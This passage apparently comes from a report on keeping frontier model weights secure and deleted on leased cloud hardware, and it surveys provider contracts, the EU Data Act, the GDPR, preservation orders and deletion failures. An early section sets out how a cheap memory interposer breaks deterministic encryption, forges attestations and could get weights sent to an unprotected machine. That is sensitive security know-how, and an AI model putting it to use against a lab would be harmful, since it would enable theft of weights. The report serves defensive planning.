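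*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) disagrees with *CloakLM* and says that Blackwell encrypts GPU memory. But its researchers couldn't test the relevant Blackwell chip because no cloud then offered it in confidential mode. *CloakLM*'s account is more likely to be right because it is more recent and gives a technical reason. Both papers say that Blackwell encrypts the links between GPUs.

Confidential computing is also easier to use on one server than on a cluster, and training a leading model takes thousands of servers. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) measured training and inference on a single server with eight GPUs. It describes transfers between servers as structurally harder to protect but doesn't measure them.

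Physical access is a more serious weakness. For under $1,000, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (*TEE.fail*, 2026) built a device that sits between a server's processor and its main memory and records the data passing between them. The memory encryption is deterministic, so the same data in the same location always produces the same encrypted text. By matching these repetitions, the team recovered a secret key that Intel's attestations depend on. They could then forge attestations for machines that had no protection, and pass NVIDIA's check by presenting an attestation from a different computer.

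If a lab's key manager accepted such a report, it would send the key to the weights to an unprotected machine, where the attacker could copy them. An outside thief would have trouble getting near the server, but a technician at the provider might not. Intel (2025) treats physical attacks of this kind as out of scope, as does AMD. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't fix the encryption on current processors with an update. A lab could limit its key manager to particular processors in known data centers, which would stop a thief with a server at home but not a dishonest technician who works there.

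Confidential computing still helps protect the weights from the provider's software and most of its remote staff, so it can reduce the number of people able to copy them while the lab is renting the machine.

### Who disposes of the drives in a leased cluster

The owner of a drive normally disposes of it. Even if a lab leases every machine in a cluster, the provider usually owns the hardware, so the provider's technicians remove failed drives and wipe the rest at the end of the lease, unless the contract says otherwise.

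Failed drives turn up throughout the lease. In a hypothetical cluster of 10,000 machines with eight drives each, an annual failure rate of 1 percent would give

10,000 × 8 × 0.01 = 800 failed drives a year.

Some of these drives won't respond to an erase command. If the provider has encrypted them with keys held outside the drive, as AWS does, no one who finds a drive can read its data. Otherwise, the data's safety depends on how securely the provider stores the drive and how soon it destroys it.

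Responsibility for the drives is less clear when one company owns the machines and another runs the building, as may happen at Anthropic's dedicated facilities. A lab that owns the drives has to arrange their disposal itself or pay the partner to do it, and the contract should also say who holds failed drives until then. A lab that leases a whole cluster has more bargaining power than an ordinary customer, and could ask to keep the failed drives or have its own staff watch the provider destroy them.

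## Whether the contracts cover model weights, and what a breach costs the provider

Cloud providers wrote their deletion terms mainly to satisfy privacy law, which deals with records about people. Model weights don't ordinarily describe anyone, and a lab usually creates them on the provider's machines, so whether a deletion promise covers them depends on how the contract defines the customer's data. The contract also limits what the lab can claim if the provider breaks the promise. Under Amazon's standard terms, the lab may be able to claim very little.

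### How each contract defines the customer's data

Google's deletion clause covers all "Customer Data", whether or not it is about people. A checkpoint that a lab has saved in a bucket almost certainly qualifies and so falls under Google's 180-day limit. A lab should still make sure that its main agreement defines "Customer Data" to include data it creates on Google's machines as well as data it uploads.

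In AWS's data processing agreement, "customer data" means personal data that the customer uploads. Weights trained on AWS are neither personal data in the usual sense nor an upload, so the agreement's commitment to delete customer data on request probably doesn't cover them. A lab could argue that its weights contain personal data because the model has memorized names and addresses from its training text. Few labs would want to make that argument, because it would encourage the people concerned to demand deletion too.

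AWS's main customer agreement uses the broader term "Your Content", which includes the software, data and text that a customer transfers to AWS, and any "computational results" that the customer derives from them using AWS's services. Weights easily fit this definition because they are the computational result of a training run. However, AWS promises to delete this content only after an account closes, and it sets no deadline. If a lab deletes a checkpoint while its account is open, no deletion promise in AWS's standard terms clearly covers the weights.

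In its standard data protection addendum, Microsoft (2025) defines customer data as all data, including software, that the customer provides to Microsoft through an online service. The definition doesn't mention data that the customer creates there. The natural reading is that a lab provides a checkpoint to Microsoft when it saves the file to Azure. But the addendum's separate definition for data from previews adds data "generated through" the customer's use, and Microsoft's lawyers could argue that the company left those words out of the main definition on purpose.

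That argument looks weak for a saved checkpoint, because it would also exclude much of what ordinary customers produce on Azure, such as edited videos and sales reports. It is stronger for weights that existed only in an accelerator's memory.

CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025, leaves less room for dispute because it covers any files or materials "uploaded, created, modified, or stored" in OpenAI's environment. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, signed in December 2023, uses the same four verbs.

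| Contract | Term | Does it cover weights created on the provider's machines? |
|---|---|---|
| Google's data processing addendum | Customer Data | Almost certainly, once the lab has saved them |
| AWS's data processing agreement | Customer data | Probably not |
| AWS's customer agreement | Your Content | Yes, as computational results |
| Microsoft's data protection addendum | Customer Data | Probably, once the lab has saved them |
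| CoreWeave's contracts with OpenAI and Meta | Processed Customer Data | Yes |

### Exceptions to the deletion promises

Google and CoreWeave may keep data longer if the law requires it. Microsoft's exception is broader, because it may keep any data that its addendum authorizes it to keep.

A provider may also be able to change its promise. AWS can rewrite both its customer agreement and the documentation that governs the timing of deletion. Changes to the agreement generally take effect as soon as AWS posts them, although it gives customers at least 12 months' notice before it withdraws an important feature, 90 days before it worsens a service-level agreement and 30 days before it raises a price. Microsoft instead fixes the terms of its addendum from when a customer buys or renews a subscription until the next renewal. It can set different terms for new features, but a customer can avoid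 those terms by not using the features.

Microsoft, like Amazon, protects customer data less in previews. For most previews, Microsoft's deletion terms still apply but its data security terms don't. A lab that tests a preview with real weights could therefore have a deletion deadline but little assurance about who can access the weights before then. Microsoft also states in the addendum that previews that accept personal data "may not retain" data after the preview ends. In context, this looks like a warning that customers could lose their files rather than a commitment to erase them.

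Files that a lab sends to technical support fall under a separate rule. If an engineer sends Microsoft a checkpoint to help find out why a training run keeps crashing, Microsoft classes that copy as professional services data. It deletes the copy when it has finished using it, or earlier if the customer asks, but sets no fixed deadline. The lab should keep a record of such copies, because deleting the original from Azure won't necessarily remove them.

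AWS doesn't count the names and tags that customers attach to their storage and machines as content. Nobody could run a model from these labels, but a bucket's name could reveal the code name of an unreleased model. A lab can avoid this by choosing meaningless names.

Microsoft's terms are more helpful when the weights are on another company's machines. They extend to systems controlled by its subprocessors, the companies it hires to handle customers' data. Microsoft must bind them to at least the same level of data protection, and it remains responsible if they fail to comply. It also gives customers six months' notice before a new subprocessor gets access to their data. If Microsoft rented machines from a subprocessor and put a lab's weights on them, the lab could still hold Microsoft to its deletion promise.

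AWS's customer agreement may not protect a checkpoint that is still waiting for deletion when the contract ends. Its list of sections that stay in force omits section 1, in which AWS promises reasonable security measures and agrees not to use customers' content except to run its services or obey the law. The whole agreement still applies if the customer goes on using AWS, but it isn't clear that storing a checkpoint until it's deleted counts as use. AWS's other terms may cover this period. Google avoids the problem by keeping its addendum in force until it has deleted everything, and CoreWeave's promises to OpenAI on access and deletion expressly continue after the contract ends.

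### What a lab could recover from AWS

If AWS fails to erase a checkpoint and somebody steals the leftover copy, the lab loses much of the benefit of its spending on training, as well as revenue if other people can run the model. Under section 9.1 of its customer agreement, AWS isn't liable for "the value of your content" or for lost profits, revenues, customers or opportunities. The lab might still be able to claim direct costs, such as the cost of investigating the theft.

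Section 9.2 then caps the remaining claim at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months for the services that gave rise to the liability, so the size of the cap depends on which services those were.

If the leftover copy was in object storage, the cap could be tiny. Take a lab that keeps a hundred 14-terabyte checkpoints, or 1.4 million gigabytes, throughout the year. At a price of $0.02 per gigabyte per month, the cap would be

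1,400,000 × $0.02 × 12 = $336,000.

The rent for a large cluster gives an idea of what it might cost to train the model again. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). A hypothetical 90-day training run that used all of this capacity would cost

3 × $1.25 billion = $3.75 billion,

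or about 11,000 times the cap.

If the leftover copy was instead on the local drive of a rented machine, the cap would depend on the rent. At the SpaceX price, 12 months' rent would be $15 billion, four times the cost of the training run. Even then, the lab couldn't recover most of its loss, because AWS excludes the value of the weights and the lost revenue.

Labs that spend heavily with Amazon have a strong reason to negotiate this wording, because a cap based on a year of a lab's total spending with Amazon would be much larger than one based on its storage bill. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports that Anthropic has committed at least $110.0 billion to Amazon, $121.3 billion to Google and $44.9 billion to Microsoft.

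Customers in the European Union get better terms, because neither the exclusions nor the cap limits AWS's liability for gross negligence or willful misconduct. A lab based in San Francisco normally contracts with AWS's American company under Washington State law and doesn't get this clause, but it can still recover damages that the law doesn't allow AWS to limit.

If AWS deletes a checkpoint six months late and nobody copies it in the meantime, the lab probably can't prove a loss. It would do better to seek an order forcing AWS to delete the file. Disputes with AWS's American company go to arbitration, and the arbitrator can order either side to act as well as to pay. The lab can also go to court to stop misuse of its intellectual property. These remedies help only if the lab finds out about the leftover copy before someone steals it. The lab can't pressure AWS by withholding part of its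 payment, because the agreement requires payment in full.

Google and Microsoft set their general limits on damages in their main customer agreements, so a lab has to read those alongside the data protection addenda. Microsoft's addendum does include a disclaimer of liability for deleting data in the way it describes. The disclaimer protects Microsoft against a customer who wanted the data back, but not against one whose data Microsoft failed to delete.

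### What OpenAI and Meta negotiated with CoreWeave

CoreWeave, a listed company, filed its negotiated OpenAI and Meta contracts with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), after removing details it considered confidential and not material to investors. The OpenAI contract is especially relevant to weights. CoreWeave (2025) announced that its deals with OpenAI totaled about $22.4 billion and that the latest would support the training of OpenAI's most advanced models.

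CoreWeave promises OpenAI a "zero retention policy", which sounds stricter than anything in the standard contracts. The main text doesn't explain the phrase. It probably means that CoreWeave keeps no copy once OpenAI has deleted a file or given up a machine, since CoreWeave has to store some data while OpenAI is training and needs its checkpoints. The details are in a set of security standards. Most of these standards are in an exhibit, and the filing gives only its title. If the exhibit conflicts with the main text, the exhibit prevails.

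CoreWeave's promise to Meta is more conventional and close to Google's. Meta can delete its own data during the contract. When the contract ends, it can ask CoreWeave to delete everything that remains, including existing copies. CoreWeave must do so as soon as reasonably practicable after a recovery period. CoreWeave redacted the length of that period, along with some words that probably set a final deadline. Google's standard customers give the deletion instruction in advance, whereas Meta has to remember to ask. A separate security clause requires CoreWeave to delete data it no longer needs for its services, which may help if Meta forgets.

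OpenAI also negotiated better protection against losing access to its data. CoreWeave can suspend OpenAI's service only for a few reasons, including a legal order, an agreed outage or an unpaid bill that OpenAI doesn't dispute. After either company ends the contract, CoreWeave generally keeps the service running for a transition period, during which OpenAI can delete its own weights. CoreWeave redacted the length of this period. Meta has less protection, because CoreWeave can suspend Meta's service whenever CoreWeave considers this necessary for the security of its network.

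If CoreWeave ends the OpenAI contract because OpenAI breached it, CoreWeave may sell the servers, transfer them or set them up for a new customer. It must remove OpenAI's technology and confidential information before selling or transferring the servers. That requirement covers only sales and transfers, so OpenAI would have to rely on the zero retention policy for servers that CoreWeave keeps and rents to somebody else. CoreWeave has a similar right to reuse Meta's servers, and the clause that grants it doesn't require CoreWeave to remove data first. Neither contract's main text requires CoreWeave to certify that it has deleted anything.

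The two customers would also have very different claims for damages. CoreWeave's deletion promise to OpenAI is part of its security obligations, so damages for a failure to delete would probably be limited by a special cap for security breaches. CoreWeave redacted the amount of that cap. No cap applies if CoreWeave breaches its duty of confidentiality, and OpenAI could then claim lost revenue too. The companies also agreed to treat losses from an unauthorized disclosure of OpenAI's data as direct damages if a breach of confidentiality caused them. This would make it harder for CoreWeave to argue that the harm from leaked weights was too indirect for OpenAI to recover damages.

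CoreWeave has to protect OpenAI's information at least as carefully as its own most important secrets. A theft wouldn't automatically be a breach of confidentiality, because OpenAI would need to show that CoreWeave had failed to take that much care.

Meta's contract also doesn't cap liability for breaches of confidentiality, but a breach of its privacy or security sections, which contain the deletion promise, doesn't count as a breach of confidentiality. CoreWeave could therefore argue that a leak caused by a missed deletion falls under the redacted cap for data and security breaches.

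| | AWS's standard agreement | CoreWeave and OpenAI | CoreWeave and Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on damages for a missed deletion | 12 months' fees for the service at fault | Redacted | Redacted |
| Cap if a breach of confidentiality leaks the weights | The same | None | None in principle, but CoreWeave could argue that the data and security cap applies |
| Lost revenue after a leak | Excluded | Possible, if CoreWeave breached confidentiality | Excluded, unless a redacted sentence allows it |
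| Gross negligence | No limits for customers in the EU | No limits | No exception in the published text |

### Other large computing contracts

Less is public about the terms of other large deals. Willison (2026) quotes a passage from SpaceX's stock market filing about its agreements with Anthropic. The passage gives the price, the term, the 90 days' notice and the two data centers, but doesn't mention data.

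Nebius (2025) attached a press release instead of the contract to its SEC report on its agreement to provide computing to Microsoft. According to The Energy Mag's *Microsoft Committed $7 Billion Upfront in Nebius AI Deal* (2026), Microsoft can claim service credits or cancel parts of the order if Nebius delivers late or has too much downtime. These remedies protect Microsoft's supply of computing but wouldn't help if Nebius failed to erase a drive.

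Anthropic's stock market filing in October 2026 came with 33 exhibits. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists financing agreements with AWS, Broadcom and Google, a lease for chips and two office leases, but no contract for cloud services. Anthropic redacted large parts of the commercial agreements, including chip prices and the revenue targets that Google's funding depends on. SEC rules let a company leave out terms that it treats as confidential and that aren't material to investors. A deletion deadline could easily meet both conditions, so even a filed contract may not show it.

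### Weights that a provider serves to its own customers

Cloud providers also hold weights so that they can sell access to a model. Anthropic offers Claude through the three largest clouds, on Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Foundry. In these arrangements Anthropic is the provider's supplier, so the standard customer terms may not apply to the weights.

The AWS customer agreement defines "Your Content" as material that a customer transfers to AWS in connection with its own account. If Anthropic delivers weights to Bedrock some other way, they may fall outside this definition, and AWS's promise to delete content after an account closes wouldn't cover them. For a company that uses Claude through Bedrock, the model is presumably "Third-Party Content". That company can close its account and have its own files deleted, but the weights will remain.

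Anthropic's separate agreement with each provider should therefore set out who deletes the weights and when. Rijo's list of exhibits doesn't include an agreement for serving Claude, although the redacted financing agreements might contain relevant terms.

Deleting weights quickly may also conflict with the provider's obligations to its own customers. AWS promises at least 12 months' notice before it discontinues a material function that a customer is using. If removing a model counts, AWS would want to keep the weights for those 12 months. AWS doesn't owe the full notice when it loses the license to someone else's intellectual property. A lab with the right to withdraw its license could therefore get its model removed sooner, but this would disrupt every company that uses it.

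A deletion clause for a hosted model also has to cover more than the files the lab delivered. The provider may have converted the weights to another number format to suit its chips, and may keep copies in many regions. If its customers can fine-tune the model, some of their customized versions may contain most of the original weights. The lab and the provider should decide in advance what happens to those versions, because the customers may believe they own them.

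### Clauses a lab could ask for

A lab could borrow some of its deletion terms from existing contracts, for example by asking its cloud provider for a data handling plan for weights. OpenAI's *Professional Services Security Measures* require a data handling plan from any subcontractor that stores customers' data on its own systems. The plan must list the storage locations, retention periods and deletion process, and OpenAI must receive it at least 15 days before the subcontractor stores any data.

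| Clause | Why a provider might refuse |
|---|---|
| The contract covers weights, checkpoints, optimizer state and any converted copies, whether the lab uploaded them or created them on the service | It may want to exclude logs and performance data |
| The provider deletes every copy, including backups, by a fixed number of days after the lab's request | Many customers share the same storage and backup systems, so a special deadline for one of them is expensive |
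| The deletion terms and documentation in force at signing continue to apply | It wants to be able to change its systems without checking old contracts |
| The lab can still order deletion while its account is suspended | The account may be in the hands of an intruder, or the provider may be under a legal order to keep the data |
| The provider gives the lab a data handling plan and keeps it up to date | The plan would reveal how its storage works |
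| An officer of the provider certifies each final deletion | The officer would have to vouch for automated systems that nobody checks file by file |
| Subcontractors and the owners of the machines accept the same terms | It may already have signed leases without them |
| No cap applies if leftover weights leak, and the provider pays a fixed sum for each day that a deletion is late | A single mistake could cost more than the whole contract earns |

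The provider has least reason to refuse the broad definition, which CoreWeave has accepted at least twice. The lab will probably find unlimited liability the hardest term to get, because a provider that charges a few hundred thousand dollars a year for storage won't readily insure a model that cost billions to train. OpenAI got CoreWeave to accept unlimited liability only for certain kinds of breach.

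As a possible compromise, the provider could pay the lab a set amount for each day deletion is late, so the lab wouldn't have to prove what the delay cost it. The companies would need to choose a reasonable amount, since courts may refuse to enforce one that looks like a punishment.

A lab may also be able to pay for stricter treatment. Under CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI, CoreWeave must treat a request for tighter security standards like a request for a new feature, and agree to it unless it is technologically or commercially impracticable. Both companies then sign a separate order that sets the price at CoreWeave's cost plus a margin. CoreWeave could more easily offer a short deletion deadline on a cluster that only one lab uses, because it could wipe the drives without affecting other customers.

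## Laws and court orders that require or block deletion

Laws can require a provider to delete a lab's weights, and courts and governments can block deletion. The EU Data Act comes closest to a general right to have weights erased, but it covers only customers in the EU who are leaving a service. Privacy law applies to a checkpoint only if someone could extract personal data from it. In the United States, investigators can make a provider keep a copy for up to 180 days without a judge's approval.

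### The erasure clause in the EU Data Act

The Data Act has applied since September 12, 2025. One of its chapters aims to make it easier to switch clouds. Under the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's online law library, every contract for a covered service must let the customer leave in these steps:

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Notice | At most two months |
| Transition, while the service keeps running | At most 30 days, or up to seven months if the provider shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible; the customer may extend it once |
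| Retrieval of any remaining data | At least 30 days |
| Full erasure | After the retrieval period; no deadline for finishing |

A provider that uses the full notice period and the shortest retrieval period would begin erasing data after about four months, or about ten months if the transition takes seven.

The contract must guarantee "full erasure", which is stronger than anything in Amazon's standard terms. But the Act doesn't define the phrase or mention backups, and a provider could argue that it has erased a file once its systems can no longer retrieve it. The guarantee also applies only if the switch "has been completed successfully". If a lab has moved its weights but is still arguing with the provider about another dataset, the provider might say the switch isn't complete.

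A lab with nothing to move can choose erasure instead of switching, and the contract then ends after the notice period. The Act's wording fits this case poorly, because the customer never completes a switch. A court would probably still expect the provider to erase the data, since the Act lists erasure as one of the customer's choices.

The clause takes effect only when the customer leaves, so it doesn't help with the checkpoints that a lab deletes every day during a training run. The chapter also covers only services provided to customers in the EU, so it probably doesn't cover the clusters that OpenAI and Anthropic, both American companies, rent through their US entities. It could cover a European subsidiary that signs its own cloud contract, or a lab based in Paris.

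### Whether weights count as the customer's data

The erasure clause covers "exportable data" and "digital assets". Exportable data means the input and output data that the customer's use of the service generates, directly or indirectly. A checkpoint easily fits this definition because it is the output of a training run. The definition excludes intellectual property and trade secrets that belong to the provider or a third party, but it still covers a lab's own.

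Digital assets are things in digital form, including applications, that the customer has a right to use independently of its cloud contract. A lab's model weights fit this definition too. The law firm Taylor Wessing describes the two categories together as essentially customer content.

The erasure clause covers only data "generated directly by the customer, or relating to the customer directly", whereas exportable data also includes data generated indirectly. A provider might argue that the clause excludes weights because its machines generated them. That argument seems weak for a model the lab designed and trained, but it could matter for copies the provider made itself, such as a version converted for its own chips.

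The answer is less clear for a company that has fine-tuned somebody else's model, because most of the weights may be a third party's intellectual property, which the definition of exportable data excludes. If the company downloaded an open model, it has a right to use those weights wherever it likes, so they probably count as its digital assets, but they probably don't if it could use the model only through the cloud provider's service.

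### Exemptions and proposed changes

The Act relaxes some rules, such as the ban on switching charges from January 2027, for services built mainly for one customer. It doesn't relax the article that contains the erasure clause, so a lab with a custom service keeps that protection. Test versions offered for a limited time are exempt from the whole chapter, so the Act doesn't protect weights on preview services, which already have weaker terms at Amazon and Microsoft.

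The Act may not cover a lab that leases an entire cluster for several years at all. It covers on-demand access to a "shared pool" of computing resources that the provider can supply and release quickly, and a building full of accelerators reserved for one lab doesn't obviously fit that definition. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* reports that the definition is contested, particularly for resellers and for companies that sell software as a service.

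The law firms also differ on when a customer can leave. Taylor Wessing says customers may terminate at any time with at most two months' notice. Greenberg Traurig says it is unclear whether this applies to fixed-term contracts. The Act's preamble supports Taylor Wessing's reading, because it allows proportionate penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early, which implies that customers can do so.

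In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the Act in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The version that Greenberg Traurig describes would exempt contracts signed on or before September 12, 2025, if they are with smaller providers or cover standard services that the provider has largely adapted to one customer. Neither exemption would apply to companies that rent out basic infrastructure such as servers and networks, so a lab renting machines would keep its rights.

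The changes aren't law yet. The EU's member states agreed their negotiating position on October 21, 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). National leaders had asked for a final deal by the end of the year, but a split within the European Parliament's largest group has paused the Parliament's own talks, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a December 2026 article from the Swedish employers' organization Svenskt Näringsliv.

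### How providers have written these duties into their terms

AWS's Service Terms automatically include its EU Data Act Addendum whenever the Act applies to a customer's use of AWS. The Act requires AWS to guarantee these customers full erasure, though AWS can comply without naming a date. This partly fills a gap in AWS's ordinary deletion terms.

Oracle's *EU Data Act Addendum* calls for customers to give at least two months' notice by email, stating which services they are leaving and whether they want to switch or erase their content. CoreWeave's *EU Data Act Addendum* overrides the main agreement where the two conflict, but applies only to orders that customers in the European Economic Area placed on or after September 12, 2025. The Act itself seems to cover older contracts too, since the proposed exemptions for them would otherwise be unnecessary.

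Latitude.sh's *Data Act Addendum (EU Data Act)* keeps charging for storage until the retrieval period is over. It also lets the provider extend the transition if there is too much data to move in 30 days. A lab probably wouldn't need the extra time. At 10 gigabytes a second, the 360 checkpoints from the hypothetical 90-day training run would take

5,040,000 GB ÷ 10 GB per second = 504,000 seconds, or about six days.

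The Data Act doesn't apply in the United Kingdom, where AWS offers a separate UK Switching Addendum. DeVore, a senior AWS lawyer, announces in *Continuing to support flexibility and control for UK customers* that UK customers get the addendum automatically. They can switch a single service or a whole account, with defined timelines, help from support staff and credits for the cost of moving data out. DeVore doesn't mention deletion, so a British lab should check the addendum's wording before assuming it offers the same guarantee of erasure.

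### Whether privacy law reaches a checkpoint

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a stricter deletion rule, but only for personal data. A cloud provider is normally a processor, which handles the data on behalf of a controller, the party that decides why and how to use it. Under Article 28(3)(g), their contract must require the processor to delete or return all the personal data when the service ends, whichever the controller prefers. The processor must also delete existing copies, unless EU or national law requires it to keep them.

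Article 28(3)(g) of the GDPR takes effect at the end of the service, as the Data Act's clause does, but it sets no deadline in days. It may cover a checkpoint, depending on whether weights count as personal data when the model can repeat names or addresses from its training text.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, addressed this in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. It rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous and told regulators to judge each case. A model counts as anonymous only if two things are very unlikely, taking into account all the means that somebody might reasonably use:

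- extracting personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model
- obtaining such data through queries, whether deliberately or by accident.

Hamburg's data protection authority had taken the opposite view five months earlier. It argued that a language model stores no personal data, because training breaks text into fragments and turns them into numerical relationships. The Board's position carries more weight because the Board represents all the national regulators, but its opinion doesn't bind the courts.

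The Board's test is harder to pass for a stored checkpoint than for a public chatbot. A company can filter private information out of its chatbot's answers, but anyone who obtains the checkpoint can run the model without those filters and try as many prompts as they like. To show that its checkpoints are anonymous, a lab would have to test the unfiltered models.

Later court decisions have left the question open. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that the same data can be personal for one organization and not for another, depending on whether each can reasonably identify the people in it. A provider that holds only encrypted weights without access to the key could use this ruling to argue that it holds no personal data. However, the case concerned written comments labeled with code numbers instead of names, not a model.

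Two copyright rulings in November 2025 addressed more directly what weights contain, and reached different conclusions. A Munich court found that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics, because simple prompts could reproduce them. The High Court in London found that Stability AI's image model didn't store copies of the pictures it was trained on. Neither court applied privacy law, but the Munich court's reasoning would also fit a model that reliably repeats somebody's address.

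The Commission proposed narrowing the GDPR's definition of personal data through the Digital Omnibus. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states want to keep the existing definition. For now, neither a lab nor its provider can be sure whether Article 28(3)(g) covers the lab's weights.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

The best-known preservation order in AI involved user conversations rather than model weights. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023 and wanted to search ChatGPT's logs for answers that reproduced its articles. OpenAI normally deletes a conversation within 30 days of a user's request.

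On May 13, 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve and set aside all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order applied even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI objected that this forced it to break its promises to users, but the district judge upheld the order in June. OpenAI said the order didn't affect its enterprise and education customers, or business customers whose agreements ruled out keeping logs.

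OpenAI's duty to save new conversations ended on September 26, 2025, under an agreement that the court approved in October. OpenAI could then return to its usual deletion schedule, but it had to keep the logs it had already saved and continue saving those of certain accounts that the newspapers had identified. People who had deleted a conversation that summer therefore couldn't assume it was gone. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the newspapers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

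A similar order could cover checkpoints. In a copyright case, the model itself may be evidence of what it memorized, and an earlier checkpoint could show when. American litigants must also take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic evidence once they expect a lawsuit, even without an order. A lab in this position would have to

1. stop its own cleanup scripts and any lifecycle rules that delete old files automatically
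2. cancel the destruction of any encryption keys that protect the evidence
3. restore relevant checkpoints that are still in soft deletion
4. ask the provider whether it can recover anything older.

If the lab deletes four checkpoints a day and keeps Google's default seven-day soft deletion period, it could restore 28 checkpoints at step 3. The features that slow deletion would help it here. A lab that had turned soft deletion off might have nothing to restore. Turning it off is lawful if the lab did so before it had any reason to expect a lawsuit.

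### What US authorities can demand from a provider

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 governs most US demands for customers' files. Its section on storage and computing services covers data that the provider received electronically from a customer and data created by processing what the customer sent. That wording fits weights trained on a rented cluster fairly well, although Congress did not write it with model weights in mind.

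Investigators can begin by asking a provider to preserve specified records it already has, without a judge's approval. Section 2703(f) requires the provider to keep those records for 90 days while the government seeks a court order, and for another 90 if the government renews the request. A provider that receives the request while a checkpoint is still recoverable must save a copy, even though the lab has asked for deletion. The legal exceptions in Google's and CoreWeave's contracts allow this.

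The government normally needs a warrant to read the files, and to get one it must convince a judge that the files probably contain evidence of a crime. It doesn't have to notify the customer when it uses a warrant. A court can forbid the provider to tell the customer if disclosure might lead somebody to destroy evidence or otherwise harm the investigation. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a provider subject to US jurisdiction must hand over data it controls even if the data is stored abroad.

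The Stored Communications Act generally prevents private litigants from using a civil subpoena to get the contents of a customer's files from the provider, so they have to ask the customer.

AWS promises in its customer agreement to tell customers about government orders to access, use, disclose or move their content, unless telling them would break the law or a binding order. The promise doesn't clearly cover a request only to preserve a copy, so a lab might not hear about one even when AWS is allowed to mention it.

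AWS goes further for its European Sovereign Cloud, a separate system inside the EU that staff based there operate. In the addendum for that service, AWS (2025) promises to

- try to redirect the authority to the customer
- seek permission to notify the customer if an order forbids it
- challenge demands that conflict with EU law or ask for too much
- disclose only the minimum if it still has to comply.

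The EU Data Act gives some of these protections the force of law for non-personal data held in the EU. If a foreign order would conflict with EU or national law and no treaty covers it, the provider may comply only if the foreign legal system requires such orders to be specific and give reasons, and lets a court review the provider's objections. The provider must also tell the customer before it complies, except where secrecy is necessary for law enforcement. An American provider could still be legally bound by a US order that EU law forbids it to obey.

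None of these orders can get anyone readable weights if the lab encrypted them before upload and later destroyed the keys. But destroying a key to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime.

### Orders to destroy a model

Regulators can also order a company to delete a model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has done this when a company built a model from data it had obtained or used improperly, so that the company couldn't keep benefiting from the data after deleting it.

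In 2021 the FTC ordered Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete within 90 days any models or algorithms it had developed with improperly collected face data, and to confirm the deletion in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. Everalbum had used customers' photos to develop face recognition and had kept photos after customers closed their accounts. In 2022 the FTC reached a similar settlement with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over an app that had collected children's data without their parents' permission.

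A sworn statement puts the company's officers at risk if they lie, but it isn't a technical test. On a rented cloud, the officer who signs it would be relying on the provider. The 90-day deadline could also pass well before Google's 180-day limit for deletion. Destroying the encryption key takes up to 75 days with Google's default settings, which would leave about two weeks to prepare the statement.

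The Everalbum order was directed at the company itself. The FTC went further in its 2023 settlement with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used face recognition to look for shoplifters. Rite Aid had to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and direct third parties to do the same. An order worded this way would clearly cover copies that a lab had given to partners, but the lab would still have to find out which partners had made further copies.

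These models were far smaller than a frontier lab's. European regulators may have a comparable power over any model that breaches the GDPR. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board said regulators could order the deletion of an unlawfully developed model if lesser measures wouldn't work and the order was proportionate.

### What AI rules require for stored weights

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have signed it. Under its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, signatories should encrypt stored weights, prevent copying to devices they don't manage, and keep a secure register of every device and location where they store unreleased weights.

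The code mentions deletion only as a point when these duties end. A signatory must protect a model until it publishes the weights for download or securely deletes them. The code doesn't define secure deletion or set a deadline for it. On a natural reading, a lab that deletes a checkpoint from Google's cloud must keep protecting it until Google has finished deleting it, which could take until day 187 with the default setting. The lab's register can list the bucket, but not the drives and backups that store its data.

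The duty also ends for any model less capable than one whose weights are already public. As open models improve, this exemption covers more of a lab's older checkpoints, which are the ones it is most likely to delete.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, including how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized transfer or modification. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. Neither law requires a developer to delete old weights or limit the number of copies. If a developer included such rules in its framework, SB 53 would require it to follow them.

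## Cases in which cloud deletion went wrong

Technology companies have failed to delete data as promised, and have deleted data a customer still needed. In at least two cases, support staff misinformed a customer about which data still existed. No publicly known case involves a frontier lab's weights, but several involve Amazon or Google, which store weights for Anthropic.

### Apple's closed AWS accounts

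In early 2023, Apple noticed unusual activity around data from AWS accounts it had closed. By April it had asked AWS's security team to check whether AWS had deleted the contents of about 2,200 accounts, all closed for more than 90 days. AWS investigated and found almost 2,000 pieces of content or metadata that it had failed to remove. Business Insider reported this in June 2024, based on an internal AWS document, and the GitHub user korniko98 quotes the main findings in *AWS deletion policy issue*.

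*How and why Apple's alert made Amazon change its AWS's data-deletion process* (Sharma, 2024) reports that AWS referred to Apple by the codename "Fruitstand" and made significant changes to its deletion process after Apple's alert. Neither summary describes those changes or includes a reply from AWS.

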